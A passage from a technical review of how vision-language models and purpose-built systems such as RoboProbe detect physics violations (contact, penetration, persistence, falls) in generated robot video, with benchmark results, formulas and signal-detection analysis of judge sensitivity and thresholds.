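| Gemini 3 Flash without the video | 4 | 183 | 5 |

When GPT-5.5 gave different answers to the two trials, it ordered them correctly in 43 of 55 cases, so it evidently gets some information about friction, mass and bounciness from the video. In most pairs, though, the difference wasn't enough to change its answer. A judge with this weakness would tend to give the same verdict on a heavy ball and a light ball that each knock a block aside, even if only the heavy one could have done it.

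### What would have happened otherwise

Yang and colleagues also used CLEVRER, a set of five-second simulated videos in which simple objects slide around a table and collide. Its questions separately test whether a model can find the causes of an event, predict what happens next, and predict what would have happened if one object had not been there. A model has to judge every option correctly to get credit for a question.

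| System | Causes | What happens next | Without one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.2% | 25.4% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash without the video | 27.0% | 24.7% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.3% | 42.7% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2% | 85.7% | 51.3% |
| PhysMind, using Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0% | 67.0% | 70.6% |

The second row also shows inflation, because the text alone raises Gemini's score on causes from 7% to 27% but gives little or no help on the other two tasks. GPT-5.5 is good at continuing motion given in its input, but does much worse when it has to remove an object and work out a new series of collisions.

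PhysMind, a system built by Yang and colleagues, does this step explicitly. It tracks each object, reconstructs its shape in three dimensions, and finds the friction, bounciness and relative masses that best fit the observed motion. To answer what would happen if an object were missing, it deletes the object from the reconstruction and reruns the physics. In a test on 100 videos, the reconstructed paths alone were not enough to answer these counterfactual questions. When the researchers gave the VLM the paths but no way to rerun the scene, its accuracy on questions about a missing object fell from 71.9% to 16.2%, while its accuracy on what happens next barely changed.

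A developer could give a judge the same kind of tool, but the tool needs accurate measurements. PhysMind got only 27.1% right on the Physion++ pairs, where small errors in measuring friction or mass change the predicted outcome.

### Learning by stacking blocks

Children learn about balance partly by building things that fall down, so perhaps VLMs need to do the same. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B and simulated towers of two to four cubes. In one task, the top cube was off-centre and the model had to say how far to move it. Some copies of the model learned by trial and error. If the tower was stable after the move, they received a reward of

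20 × e^(−d²)

where d is the cube's distance from the best position. Others learned by copying correct answers. Both methods worked almost perfectly, with average rewards of 19.999 and 20.

The researchers then asked the same models whether towers were stable. The answer depends on the same quantity as the first task, because the top cube falls when its centre is past the edge of the cube below. The models trained by copying answers scored 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models trained by trial and error scored 62% according to the paper's text, but 79% according to its table. Models trained directly on judging stability scored 94% by trial and error and 97% by copying, but even these scored only about 60% on photographs of real wooden towers, which is below the human average.

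The models also failed after a smaller change to the task. Models that had learned to move a cube sideways from the floor beside a tower to the tower's centre earned a reward of about zero when they had to centre a cube that was already on top. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues conclude that both methods taught the models task-specific shortcuts and little physics that carried over to other tasks.

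As with the hidden objects that Ballout and colleagues studied, the model's internal activations contained the relevant information. A simple classifier could read a tower's stability from them, even before any training, far more accurately than the model could answer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a few pixels along the centre line are enough to determine stability in these pictures, and the classifier may have used only those.

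The models were small, and in most of the experiments they made one move and weren't shown the result. A version with three pictures in sequence was no better at transferring the skill, but larger models with more varied training might be. Until someone shows that, a developer who trains a judge to spot one kind of instability shouldn't assume it will spot others.

### Does a judge need to predict?

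Most of these tests hide the outcome, whereas a judge of generated video receives the whole clip. It could be weak at predicting a fall and still notice that a fall went wrong. (A monitor on a real robot has no such advantage, because an alarm after the fall is too late.)

This objection is right for some violations. If a cup hangs in mid-air in plain view for two seconds, the judge only has to recognize that nothing is holding it up, which includes checking the picture for a thread or a glass shelf. The cup appears in every sampled frame, and the judge doesn't need to know its mass or how fast it should fall. Tests of prediction therefore underestimate how well a judge can catch errors like this one. But IntPhys 2 also shows the whole event, and the VLMs of 2025 still scored close to chance on it.

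A fall that is too slow is harder to catch. Upadhyay and colleagues measured the acceleration of falling objects in generated video and found that the path usually looked realistic while the speed did not. In simulated scenes of free fall, objects accelerated at an average of 5.8 m/s² in videos from Kling 3.0 and 1.2 m/s² in videos from Runway Gen-4.5, instead of 9.8. Both generators started from a single image, which contains no information about speed. The time an object takes to fall a height h with acceleration a is

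t = √(2h/a)

so a cup falling 75 centimetres takes 0.39 seconds in reality and 0.51 seconds at Kling's average, a difference that sparse frame sampling can hide. Even with every frame, a judge would need to know the height, because 0.51 seconds is the correct time for a drop of 1.26 metres. It would also have to decide whether the clip was meant to be in slow motion.

Here the judge has to work out how long the fall should have taken and compare that with the clip. Current VLMs are not reliable at this sort of calculation. *TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLMs on 410 mostly numerical questions about real videos, and the best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, answered 50.4% correctly. Many of the questions also require looking up facts such as an object's mass, so the score doesn't reflect motion measurement alone. Upadhyay and colleagues did better with tracking software and a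 checkerboard of known size in the background, measuring an average acceleration of 9.78 m/s² for real drops, but few generated clips contain a checkerboard. Some developers may decide, like Chen and colleagues, to leave exact speed out of the assessment.

Causes can be equally hard to judge from the outcome. One Physics-IQ scene has a rubber duck in the middle of a row of dominoes. A video in which the whole row falls looks normal, but it is wrong if the duck should have stopped the dominoes. Checking this requires predicting how a falling domino would move a duck of that weight.

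The hardest case is an unstable object that stays up, such as a tower that should have toppled. A cup in mid-air looks wrong, but a block that overhangs a table too far to balance looks ordinary in every frame. The only sign of a violation is that the block doesn't fall, and a judge can't detect that unless it predicts the fall. If a robot policy leaves the block there during a test inside a world model, and the world model keeps it in place, a judge that checks only for strange events will record a successful placement, even though a real block would drop as soon as the gripper let go.

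## Contact and solidity in robot video

A robot has to touch a block before it can put it anywhere, and many errors in generated robot video happen where the gripper, the object and its container meet. Let d be the distance between two surfaces, with a negative value if one solid has entered the other:

- d > 0: there is a gap, so neither can push the other
- d = 0: they touch
- d < 0: they overlap, which solid objects can't do

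A contact violation is motion that starts while d, the signed distance between two objects, is still positive. A solidity violation, or penetration, is any moment when d is negative. To detect either one, a judge has to work out the sign of d from flat images, where the distance may be only a few millimetres.

### What a frame leaves out

A camera places a point with sideways position X and distance Z at the horizontal image position

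u = f X / Z

where f is the focal length. All the points on one line of sight have the same X/Z, so they land on the same pixel. A gripper 60 centimetres from the camera can therefore cover part of a cup at 65 centimetres and look as if it is touching it, with 5 centimetres of air in between. The gap does make the gripper look slightly larger, but a finger that would be 20 pixels wide at the cup's distance is still less than 22 pixels wide at 60 centimetres. A shadow may settle the matter if the picture shows one.

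Penetrations can also be short. *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, November 2026) introduced RP-Bench, a benchmark of generated robot videos that average about 108 frames. A VLM that receives 16 evenly spaced frames gets about one in seven, so those frames will more likely than not miss an error that lasts three frames. The robot's hand also hides at least a fifth of the object's outline at some point in 55% of the videos, and at least half in 30%.

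People usually work around these problems by watching the object. If the cup rises with the gripper, they infer that the gripper is holding it. A judge of generated video can't rely on that inference, because the cup may be rising by itself, which is the error the judge should catch.

### Five kinds of violation

RP-Bench contains 239 tasks from 12 datasets of real robot recordings, including pouring, pushing, tool use and two-handed work. Five generators produced 761 videos, each from the first frame of a recording and a text description. ABot-PhysWorld, Cosmos 2.5 and Cosmos3 Nano are world models for robots and other physical machines, while HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Wan2.2 5B are general video generators. The benchmark also includes 130 of the real recordings, which count as free of violations.

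Two annotators labelled every generated video for five kinds of violation, then discussed their disagreements. The last column below gives the number of videos that both annotators had marked before the discussion, as a share of those that at least one had marked.

| Violation | What counts | Same label | Marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | An object moves without the robot applying a force to it | 90.3% | 80% |
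| Object persistence | An object duplicates, appears from nowhere or vanishes in view | 94.6% | 81% |
| Solidity | Two solids, or the robot's hand and a solid, penetrate each other | 88.3% | 59% |
| Robot deformation | A rigid part of the robot changes shape or appearance | 85.7% | 81% |
| Object deformation | The handled object changes shape or appearance | 88.6% | 72% |

People also have trouble identifying penetration. Of the 219 videos in which at least one of the two annotators found penetration, both found it in only 130. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67 for solidity and 0.86 for persistence. Even a very good judge would probably disagree with some of the final solidity labels.

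Yang, Ni and colleagues gave three current VLMs 16 evenly spaced frames per video and asked a separate question about each kind of violation. They compared the VLMs with older judges trained to score video and with their own system, RoboProbe, which combines VLMs with measurements. The table gives AUROC.

| System | Persistence | Object deformation | Contact | Robot deformation | Solidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
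| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.781 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.911 | 0.735 | 0.744 | 0.770 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.829 | 0.764 | 0.728 | 0.757 | 0.654 |
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.729 | 0.622 | 0.698 | 0.609 | 0.687 |
| PhyJudge-9B | 0.717 | 0.599 | 0.609 | not tested | 0.627 |
| RoboProbe | 0.957 | 0.881 | 0.889 | 0.851 | 0.894 |

All three VLMs do best on persistence and worst on solidity. A second copy of a cup is large and may stay in view for many frames, while a finger passing through the cup's wall may affect only a small patch for a moment. The trained judges do worse than Gemini 4 Argon on every kind of violation, even though RoboJudge's training data included videos from four of the five generators. A third trained judge, from WorldModelBench, output "no" to the contact question for every video, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

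These scores are far better than the near-chance results on IntPhys 2, but the two tests aren't equivalent. RP-Bench doesn't pair each video that contains a violation with a matching video that doesn't, so a judge can gain points by noticing that a video looks poor in general. It can also gain points by recognizing which model generated the video, since annotators found penetrations in 53% of Wan2.2's videos and about 11% of those from the two Cosmos models.

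Scores within a single generator's videos remove the second advantage. For solidity, Gemini 4 Argon then gets 0.832 on HunyuanVideo, 0.777 on Wan2.2, 0.756 on ABot-PhysWorld, 0.708 on Cosmos3 Nano and 0.562 on Cosmos 2.5. The average is 0.727, compared with 0.781 on the whole benchmark. For contact, the same calculation lowers its score from 0.800 to 0.728. (The Cosmos 2.5 figure rests on only 15 videos with a penetration, so it is imprecise.)

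### Measuring a penetration

RoboProbe still uses a VLM to judge solidity, but it uses geometry to choose which frames the VLM receives.

1. Gemini 3.8 Flash looks at six frames and identifies the cup as the moving object and the box as the fixed one. It marks both in an early frame, and a segmentation model, SAM3, then outlines them throughout the video.
2. A reconstruction model, MoSE3, turns the outlined pixels into points in three dimensions. It works on a close crop, because the relevant gaps are small.
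3. The software fits surfaces to the sides and top of the box. Gemini 3.8 Flash says which of them are solid and which are openings. Removing the openings leaves free edges, such as the rim of an open box, and the cup may reach the far side of a solid surface only by clearing one of these edges.
4. The software looks for moments when the cup seems to cross a solid surface without clearing an edge. If the surface is opaque, it checks whether the surface gradually hides the cup. If the surface is transparent, it compares depths. To find a cup stuck partway through a surface, it counts the points on each side.
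5. Every frame gets a risk from 0 to 1. The software selects up to six frames around the riskiest moment for the cup and the box, and up to six for the gripper and the cup, and crops them so that the interaction fills the picture. Full views from other parts of the video bring the total to 16.
6. Gemini 4 Argon receives the 16 frames in order and estimates the probability that one solid passes through another. RoboProbe uses this probability as its score.

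The count in step 4 works as follows. Let X be the set of the cup's points near the surface, and d(x) the distance of a point x from the surface, positive on one side and negative on the other. The shares of the cup on the two sides are

f⁺ = |{x in X : d(x) > τℓ}| / |X|

f⁻ = |{x in X : d(x) < −τℓ}| / |X|

where ℓ is the height of the box and τ is 0.10. Vertical bars around a set mean the number of points in it. A frame is at risk if both shares are at least 0.10 for three reconstructed frames in a row and the cup has not cleared the edge.

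For a box 20 centimetres high, the margin τℓ is 2 centimetres. Say the cup has 200 points, of which 60 lie more than 2 centimetres outside the wall, 100 lie more than 2 centimetres inside it, and 40 lie in between. Then f⁺ is 0.30 and f⁻ is 0.50, so the cup is stuck through the wall. If the cup were leaning against the outside, f⁻ would be 0. The margin prevents small reconstruction errors from being counted as penetrations, but it also makes the test miss a cup that sinks only 1 centimetre into the wall.

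### Measuring contact

For contact, Yang, Ni and colleagues use close-up pictures instead of a three-dimensional model. One program tracks when the object moves. Another finds up to 12 moments when the outlines of the gripper and the object come closest. For each moment t, a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, receives crops of that frame and the two before it. It chooses between a clear gap, an unclear case and a visible touch, and its instructions forbid it to infer contact from the object's motion. The score is

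s = 100 × (P_C + ½ P_U)

where P_C is the probability it gives to a touch and P_U the probability it gives to "unclear". With a 60% chance of a touch and a 30% chance of "unclear", s is 75. RoboProbe keeps the highest score among the moments that the object's motion follows within 36 frames, since one believable touch before the motion is enough. It only looks forward from each moment. Otherwise, a gripper that caught up with a cup already moving by itself would get credit for moving it.

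RoboProbe then ranks each video by this measure and by Gemini 4 Argon's answer from 16 evenly spaced frames, and averages the two ranks. On the 583 videos for which the close-up measurement worked, that measurement alone had an AUROC of 0.803 and Gemini alone had 0.762. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.883, evidently because they make different mistakes.

RoboProbe's measurements depend on outlining the right objects. Before RoboProbe assigns a final score, an agent built on Gemini 4 Argon checks the outlines and can have them redrawn. The agent has no access to the score or the human label. Redrawing the outlines for 52 videos raised the contact AUROC on those videos from 0.791 to 0.923.

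The other three measurements also supplement or replace a VLM's judgment with tracking. For persistence, the software tracks the handled object and checks for copies and sudden disappearances. For robot deformation, it finds the rotation and shift that best explain how the points on a rigid part moved, then measures the movement they don't explain. For object deformation, it compares the object's appearance with an early, unobstructed view.

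### The same model with better frames

For solidity, Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.781 with evenly spaced frames and 0.894 with frames selected using the geometry. Both sets had 16 frames and were used with the same basic question, so the improvement doesn't come from more frames. Evenly spaced frames can miss a penetration or show it as a few pixels in a wide view. The selected frames include the last safe moment, the approach and the apparent crossing, so the model can compare the objects just before and after it.

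However, besides changing the timing, the experiment also enlarged the selected frames and added a paragraph to inform the model which frames showed the interaction closely and that this didn't mean anything was wrong. Yang, Ni and colleagues don't report how much each change contributed. In a smaller comparison on 20 development videos, selecting frames raised the score from 0.636 to 0.843.

Much of the VLM's weakness on solidity therefore comes from its input. It can recognize many penetrations when given a close view of them, so better frame selection could improve a judge without retraining the model. VLMs may need less help with obvious penetrations, since current models caught most cases of walking through walls on another benchmark, NoPeBench.

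The models also named different frames as evidence. An annotator marked the start of the penetration in 152 videos. Given evenly spaced frames, Gemini named a frame within five frames of that mark in 28% of the videos, compared with 58% for RoboProbe and 13% for a baseline that always names the middle frame. Sampling can't fully explain Gemini's low figure, because Gemini received one frame in seven, and at least one of those was nearly always within five frames of the mark. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini, because its instructions asked for the frame where the penetration was clearest, not the one where it began.

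### How many flags are right

To turn scores into flags, Yang, Ni and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest Youden's J for each method and kind of violation. Annotators found a penetration in 25 of Cosmos3 Nano's 239 videos, or 10.5%. Gemini 4 Argon, with evenly spaced frames, flagged 66, or 27.6%. Even if its flags included all 25, the other 41 would be wrong, so its precision is at most 25/66, or 38%. In general,

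precision ≤ (share of videos with a violation) / (share of videos flagged)

This is an upper limit, and the true figure falls with every violation that the judge misses. If Gemini caught 15 of the 25, its precision would be 23%. The same calculation for all five kinds of violation in Cosmos3 Nano's videos gives:

| Violation | Found by people | Flagged by Gemini | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
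| Contact | 19.7% | 27.6% | 71% |
| Persistence | 12.6% | 15.9% | 79% |
| Solidity | 10.5% | 27.6% | 38% |
| Robot deformation | 73.8% | 67.3% | 100% |
| Object deformation | 23.7% | 30.0% | 79% |

RoboProbe has the same problem with solidity. It flagged 71 of Cosmos3 Nano's videos, and at most 35% of those flags can be right. Across all five generators, it caught 92% of the penetrations, but only about half of its roughly 284 flags were correct.

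The choice of threshold is partly responsible. Youden's J weighs the share of penetrations caught against the share of clean videos flagged. Clean videos outnumber those with a penetration by almost five to one in RP-Bench, so maximizing J can add up to four false flags for each extra penetration caught. That may suit a developer who can spare some good clips, but anyone who treats a flag as a finding needs a higher threshold and will miss more penetrations.

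Yang, Ni and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same videos they report results on, which makes both methods look better. When they chose RoboProbe's thresholds without videos from the generator being tested, its flag rates changed by at most 6.2 percentage points, and its solidity flag rates didn't change at all. They report no such check for Gemini.

Errors like these can also make a ranking of generators wrong if they are more common for some generators than others. Gemini flagged penetrations in 35.6% of Cosmos 2.5's videos and 30.4% of HunyuanVideo's, but annotators found them in 11.4% and 21.6%, which reverses the order. On the 130 tasks that all five generators attempted, Gemini's solidity flags put about three of the ten pairs of generators in the wrong order, while RoboProbe got every pair right. Both methods ranked the generators correctly on contact and persistence.

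RoboProbe raises more false alarms than Gemini on real video for three of the five kinds of violation.

| Violation | Real recordings flagged by RoboProbe | Real recordings flagged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | 17.7% | 8.5% |
| Persistence | 12.3% | 0.8% |
| Solidity | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Robot deformation | 12.6% | 15.7% |
| Object deformation | 8.4% | 13.4% |

A developer who used RoboProbe to clean a mixed collection of real and generated video would therefore discard a lot of real footage. RoboProbe also tracks persistence only for the handled object, and it doesn't score soft or hinged objects for deformation. Its contact and persistence scores are ranks within a collection, so scoring a single new video requires other videos to compare it with. The solidity measurement takes more than a minute per video on a data-centre chip, in addition to paid calls to Gemini.

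### An outside check

All these results use labels from the team that built RoboProbe. For an independent test, the team used *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), in which people graded videos from robot world models on 16 aspects of physical consistency. For one aspect, graders judged whether the object moves only after the robot touches it, and motion that started more than three frames too early counted as a clear violation. For another, they judged whether solid objects penetrate each other.

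| MiraBench item | Videos | With a violation | RoboProbe | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 80 | 8 | 0.763 | 0.748 |
| Penetration | 70 | 27 | 0.787 | 0.736 |
| Object's colour | 139 | 69 | 0.788 | 0.780 |

RoboProbe's lead on solidity shrinks from 0.113 to 0.051, and its leads on the other two items are negligible. Eight contact violations are too few to support any conclusion. Yang, Ni and colleagues left out the minor contact and penetration violations, which should have made those two tests easier, yet RoboProbe scored about 0.11 lower on solidity than on its own benchmark. Careful frame selection probably helps on new videos too, but by less than the RP-Bench results suggest.

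MiraBench's automatic judge does not assess contact or penetration, although people graded both. It uses the open VLM InternVL3-78B to check whether the main object still looks the same in pairs of frames from different parts of a clip. For falling and sliding objects, it tracks the motion and fits curves to it, using the VLM only to check that the clip shows a robot and some movement.

Yang, Shen and colleagues tested for the most damaging contact error, in which the world model shows a grasp succeeding when it should have failed. They took robot commands that complete a task and altered them so that the task should fail, for example by opening the hand while it was carrying the object. A faithful world model should then show the object falling. DreamDojo, a robot world model with 2 billion parameters, showed a failure in 48.7% of such cases. Further training on demonstrations from a humanoid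 robot raised its success rate with normal commands from 14% to 92%, but it then showed a failure in only 23.1% of cases with altered commands. Demonstrations mostly show robots succeeding, so the model had apparently learned to show success whatever the commands were.

The test relies on every spoiled command failing in reality, but the milder ones might not. One of them halves the hand's closing commands, and a weak grip might still hold a light apple. The scoring is sensible, though. The VLM compares late frames from the normal and spoiled versions and judges whether the object is in roughly the same place, without having to decide whether the fingers touched it. On 294 clear cases, it agreed with people 87.8% of the time.

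### A second camera

A second camera can also clarify depth. A gripper that covers a cup in the front view may be visibly 5 centimetres short of it in the side view. In generated video, this works only if both views show the same scene and the judge can compare them. *RoboWorM* (Le Thien, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested how well VLMs make that comparison. People rated 300 two-camera videos as good, medium or bad for consistency between the views. They also rated 291 single-camera videos, in short segments, for whether the robot deformed, jumped or moved in impossible ways.

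Four VLMs rated the same material, and Gemma 4 31B did best overall. The table gives Gemma's best result in each case, next to a measurement that Le Thien and colleagues designed for the purpose. A correlation of 1 means the scores ranked the videos in the same order as people did, and 0 means no relation.

| Test | Gemma 4 31B | Purpose-built measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency between views (correlation with people) | 0.326 | 0.749 |
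| Two-armed robots (same rating as people) | 52.0% | 84.2% |
| Humanoid robots (same rating as people) | 58.8% | 59.1% |
| Single-arm robots (same rating as people) | 74.0% | 59.1% |

To compare views, the software estimates the depth of every pixel, rebuilds the scene and projects it back into each camera. It then checks whether colours and depths match and whether the cameras stay still. To check the robot's own physics, a model trained on real footage estimates the joints' positions in three dimensions. The distance between two joints on a rigid part should stay constant, so the software treats large changes as errors. It also treats sudden jerks as errors.

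VLMs are clearly weak at comparing views, but the results for the robot's physics are mixed. Gemma was better on single-arm robots, and the purpose-built measurement had the advantage of using nine human-rated videos per type of robot to set its cut-offs. The labels are also noisy, since two raters agreed on only 53.6% of the segments and 56.0% of the two-camera videos, and an expert decided the rest. Neither measurement checks contact, so it is unknown whether a second view would help a VLM detect a grasp with a gap.

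Asking the VLMs to reason before answering helped greatly in the shell game but made little difference to how well they matched people's judgments of the robot's physics. In the robot videos, the models had probably misread the picture before they began reasoning. Reasoning also made some judges less consistent. The share of two-camera videos on which Qwen 3.6 Plus gave the same verdict in all three runs fell from 77% without reasoning to 34% with it.

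## Failing to see a violation and failing to report it

A VLM may call a flawed video realistic for either of two reasons. It may lack sensitivity, so that it scores flawed videos no differently from good ones. Or its threshold may be too high, so that flawed videos get worse scores, but not bad enough to trigger a flag. A developer can correct the threshold with a few hundred labelled videos. Raising sensitivity is harder because it requires better input, a better question or a better model.

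### Two judges that approve everything

Suppose two judges score ten videos from 0 to 10 and flag any video that scores 5 or more.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for five violating videos | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 3, 3, 1 |
| Scores for five clean videos | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| J when flagging at 5 or more | 0 | 0 |
| J when flagging at 3 or more | 0 | 0.6 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.86 |

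Neither judge flags anything at first, so their verdicts alone don't distinguish them. When the threshold is lowered to 3, Judge B catches four of the five violations and wrongly flags one clean video. Judge A has no useful threshold, because it flags as many clean videos as violating ones at every threshold.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse tests of hearing and vision, gives each property its own number. Assume that a judge's evidence for a violation follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for clean videos, and the same curve moved up by d′ for violating ones. The judge flags a video when the evidence exceeds a threshold c. Then

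share of violating videos flagged = Φ(d′ − c)

share of clean videos flagged = Φ(−c)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a value from the standard bell curve is below z. J is the difference between these two shares, so it depends on both d′ and c. AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), which doesn't contain c at all.

Very different judges can therefore have the same J. A judge that flags 20% of violating videos and 1% of clean ones has a J of 0.19, and so does one that flags 60% and 41%. If the bell-curve assumption holds, the first has an AUROC of about 0.85 and the second only about 0.63.

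### Untrained viewers against VLMs

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, March 2026) compared VLMs with ordinary viewers. It started from 1,734 real third-person clips of physical events and 752 first-person clips of people working in kitchens. Five generators (Hailuo 2.3, Kling 2.5, Sora 2, Wan 2.2 and Veo 3.1 Fast) produced their own versions of the clips from each clip's first frame and a caption.

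For the viewing test, the researchers screened the generated videos and kept only those with clear physical errors. They also removed the first 20 frames of every clip and trimmed the generated ones to four to eight seconds, so that viewers couldn't identify the generated clips by an odd start or by their length. Sixteen untrained people watched equal numbers of real and generated clips. The researchers told them to call a clip realistic unless they noticed a clear error.

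The ten VLMs were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, two sizes of Qwen3-VL, and Cosmos-Reason 1 and 2. The table gives J as a percentage.

| | Third-person video | First-person video |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers, lowest to highest of the five generators | 24.9–37.1% | 48.4–61.8% |
| Best VLM result | 19.1% | 9.8% |

Because of the screening, accepting a generated clip was always a mistake. But every clean clip was real, so people could gain points by noticing that a clip looked generated, even if they missed the physical error. This may explain some of their lead. Their scores on third-person video are also low for clips with clear errors, partly because they were instructed to favour "realistic" when in doubt.

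The VLMs rated almost every video as realistic. Gemini 3.0 Pro failed to flag more than 74% of the flawed third-person clips and 90% of the first-person ones, which would make it nearly useless as a filter. In a separate part of the study, trained annotators found at least one error in 83.3% of the third-person generated videos. If Gemini missed 74% of those flawed videos and accepted every clean one, about 79% of the videos it accepted would contain an error. The real figure would probably be higher, because the 83.3% includes subtler errors than the viewing test did.

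Zhang and colleagues then tried giving the models more frames. This table also gives J.

| | Third-person (Kling 2.5) | First-person (Veo 3.1 Fast) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers | 24.9% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 1 frame a second | 13.7% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 5 frames a second | 10.5% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 10 frames a second | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 12 frames | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, 48 frames | 2.6% | 2.6% |

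Reasoning before answering helped just as little, raising J by about two percentage points at most. The researchers suggest that the image encoder misses brief visual cues, which would leave the reasoning nothing to work with. They may be right, but a high threshold for reporting violations would produce similar results. If a model calls nearly every video realistic, better evidence can improve its internal scores without changing many answers. J is calculated only from the answers, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

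J can also credit a model that flags a clip for the wrong reason. In one generated clip, a piece of ice sprays water without any cause and grows as it melts. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged the clip but cited a shadow that wasn't there and gave the wrong time for the violation.

### Telling a model that a video is generated

If VLMs have a threshold problem, making them more suspicious should make them flag more videos, both with and without violations. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *PhyDetEx*, did this by stating in one version of the prompt that a video generator had made the video. The other version didn't mention the video's source.

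Their test videos came from *Impossible Videos* (Bai, Ci and Shou, 2025), an early benchmark covering 14 categories of events that defy physical, biological, geographical or social laws. According to *TRAVL* (2025), the wording of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions pushes models towards the implausible options, so a model can often answer without the video.

Wang and colleagues avoided those questions and asked for a plain verdict on 535 videos that break physical laws and 650 real ones.

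| Model | Bad videos flagged (no hint → hint) | Good videos accepted (no hint → hint) | J (no hint → hint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5, 8B | 52.3% → 87.3% | 76.9% → 48.3% | 29.2% → 35.6% |
| InternVL2.5, 26B | 65.2% → 90.5% | 78.0% → 51.5% | 43.2% → 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 53.1% → 64.9% | 73.9% → 69.9% | 26.9% → 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 46.0% → 60.8% | 94.6% → 82.5% | 40.6% → 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 51.2% → 56.1% | 88.5% → 87.1% | 39.7% → 43.2% |

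With the hint, all five models caught more violations but also rejected more good videos. The clearest case is the larger InternVL, which caught 25 percentage points more of the bad videos and rejected 26 points more of the good ones, so its J barely changed. By the formulas above, its threshold fell from 0.77 to 0.04, while d′ rose only from 1.16 to 1.35. J rose by six to eight points for the two smallest models, so the hint may have improved their sensitivity a little.

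A simple account of this uses Bayes' rule:

odds of a violation after watching = odds before watching × strength of the evidence

Suppose a video contains a cue that is 20 times as common in violating videos as in clean ones. If only 1% of videos contain a violation, the cue raises the odds to 20 to 99, a probability of 17%, and "realistic" is still the better answer. If half do, the same cue makes a violation 95% likely. VLMs learn mostly from real footage, in which violations don't occur, so they plausibly start from very low odds. Wang and colleagues give roughly this explanation. The hint raises the starting odds for every video by the same factor, so less evidence is needed to report a violation, but the ranking of videos by probability of a violation stays the same.

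The experiment has two weaknesses. All the good videos were real, so the hint was false for every one of them. The hint would be true for someone filtering generated clips, and the rate of false flags might differ. The paper also gives two different figures, in separate tables, for the share of bad videos the 32B Qwen model flagged without a hint (46.0% and 63.2%), so the smaller changes in J mean little.

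The same researchers built a second test in which some of the good videos are also generated, so that models can't score well just by telling real footage from generated footage. Qwen2.5-VL 72B flagged 54.0% of the bad videos and 8.8% of the good ones, while the 32B version flagged 35.6% and 3.6%. By the formulas, the two models have nearly the same sensitivity (d′ of 1.45 and 1.43), and almost all of the difference in their flagging rates comes from the threshold.

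Wang and colleagues compare models mainly by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Their published figures match an F1 calculated for the good videos rather than the bad ones. If there are equal numbers of good and bad videos, a judge that approves everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 66.7%. MiniCPM-V 4.5 scored 68.0% while catching only 10.4% of the violations. Anyone choosing a judge by this measure could easily pick one that approves almost every video.

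### Asking about specific errors

Rewording the question can also improve sensitivity. *PhysicsLENS* compares two questions put to ten open VLMs about generated robot videos. The standard question asks whether a video is physically plausible. The other lists specific errors, such as objects that pass through one another, vanish, float, change shape impossibly or move without contact. It also tells the model to ignore the amount of movement and whether the robot completed its task. Each model received eight frames per video, and its score was the probability it gave to the relevant answer.

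| Model | Standard question (AUROC) | Specific errors (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| InternVL3, 14B | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24B | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Average of all ten | 0.53 | 0.64 |

These figures are for the 320 videos whose prompts matched what the first frame showed. Unlike the hint that a video was generated, the new question can't have worked just by lowering the threshold. If it had only multiplied Qwen3-VL's odds of a violation by ten for every video, all the scores would have gone up, but the videos would have stayed in the same order and the AUROC would still have been 0.55. The AUROC reached 0.75 because the model put many pairs of videos in a different order.

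The images hadn't changed, so the model must already have been extracting some of the relevant information from them, and something else was probably influencing its answers to the standard question. One of the four generators, MAGI, often produced a robot that hardly moved, and people rated its videos as the most plausible. A VLM that marked those videos down because the robot had failed its task would have disagreed with the human ratings. The instruction to ignore task success and movement would correct that error without making the model any better at noticing, say, a hand passing through a cup. The paper doesn't test this instruction separately from the list of errors, so the list may account for only part of the improvement.

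The gain was smaller on VideoPhy-2, another collection of generated videos, where Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 0.645 to 0.720. When a prompt specified a property that the first frame couldn't show, such as tea as thick as molasses, the same model still reached only 0.57 at judging whether the video reflected it.

### When each object looks right on its own

Listing errors helps when a developer knows what they look like. The violations in *Principia* are harder to describe, because each object's motion can look normal on its own. The benchmark shows two objects that obey the same law and tests whether their motions have the right relationship. For example, two blocks of the same material but different mass slide down equal slopes. Each accelerates at

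a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

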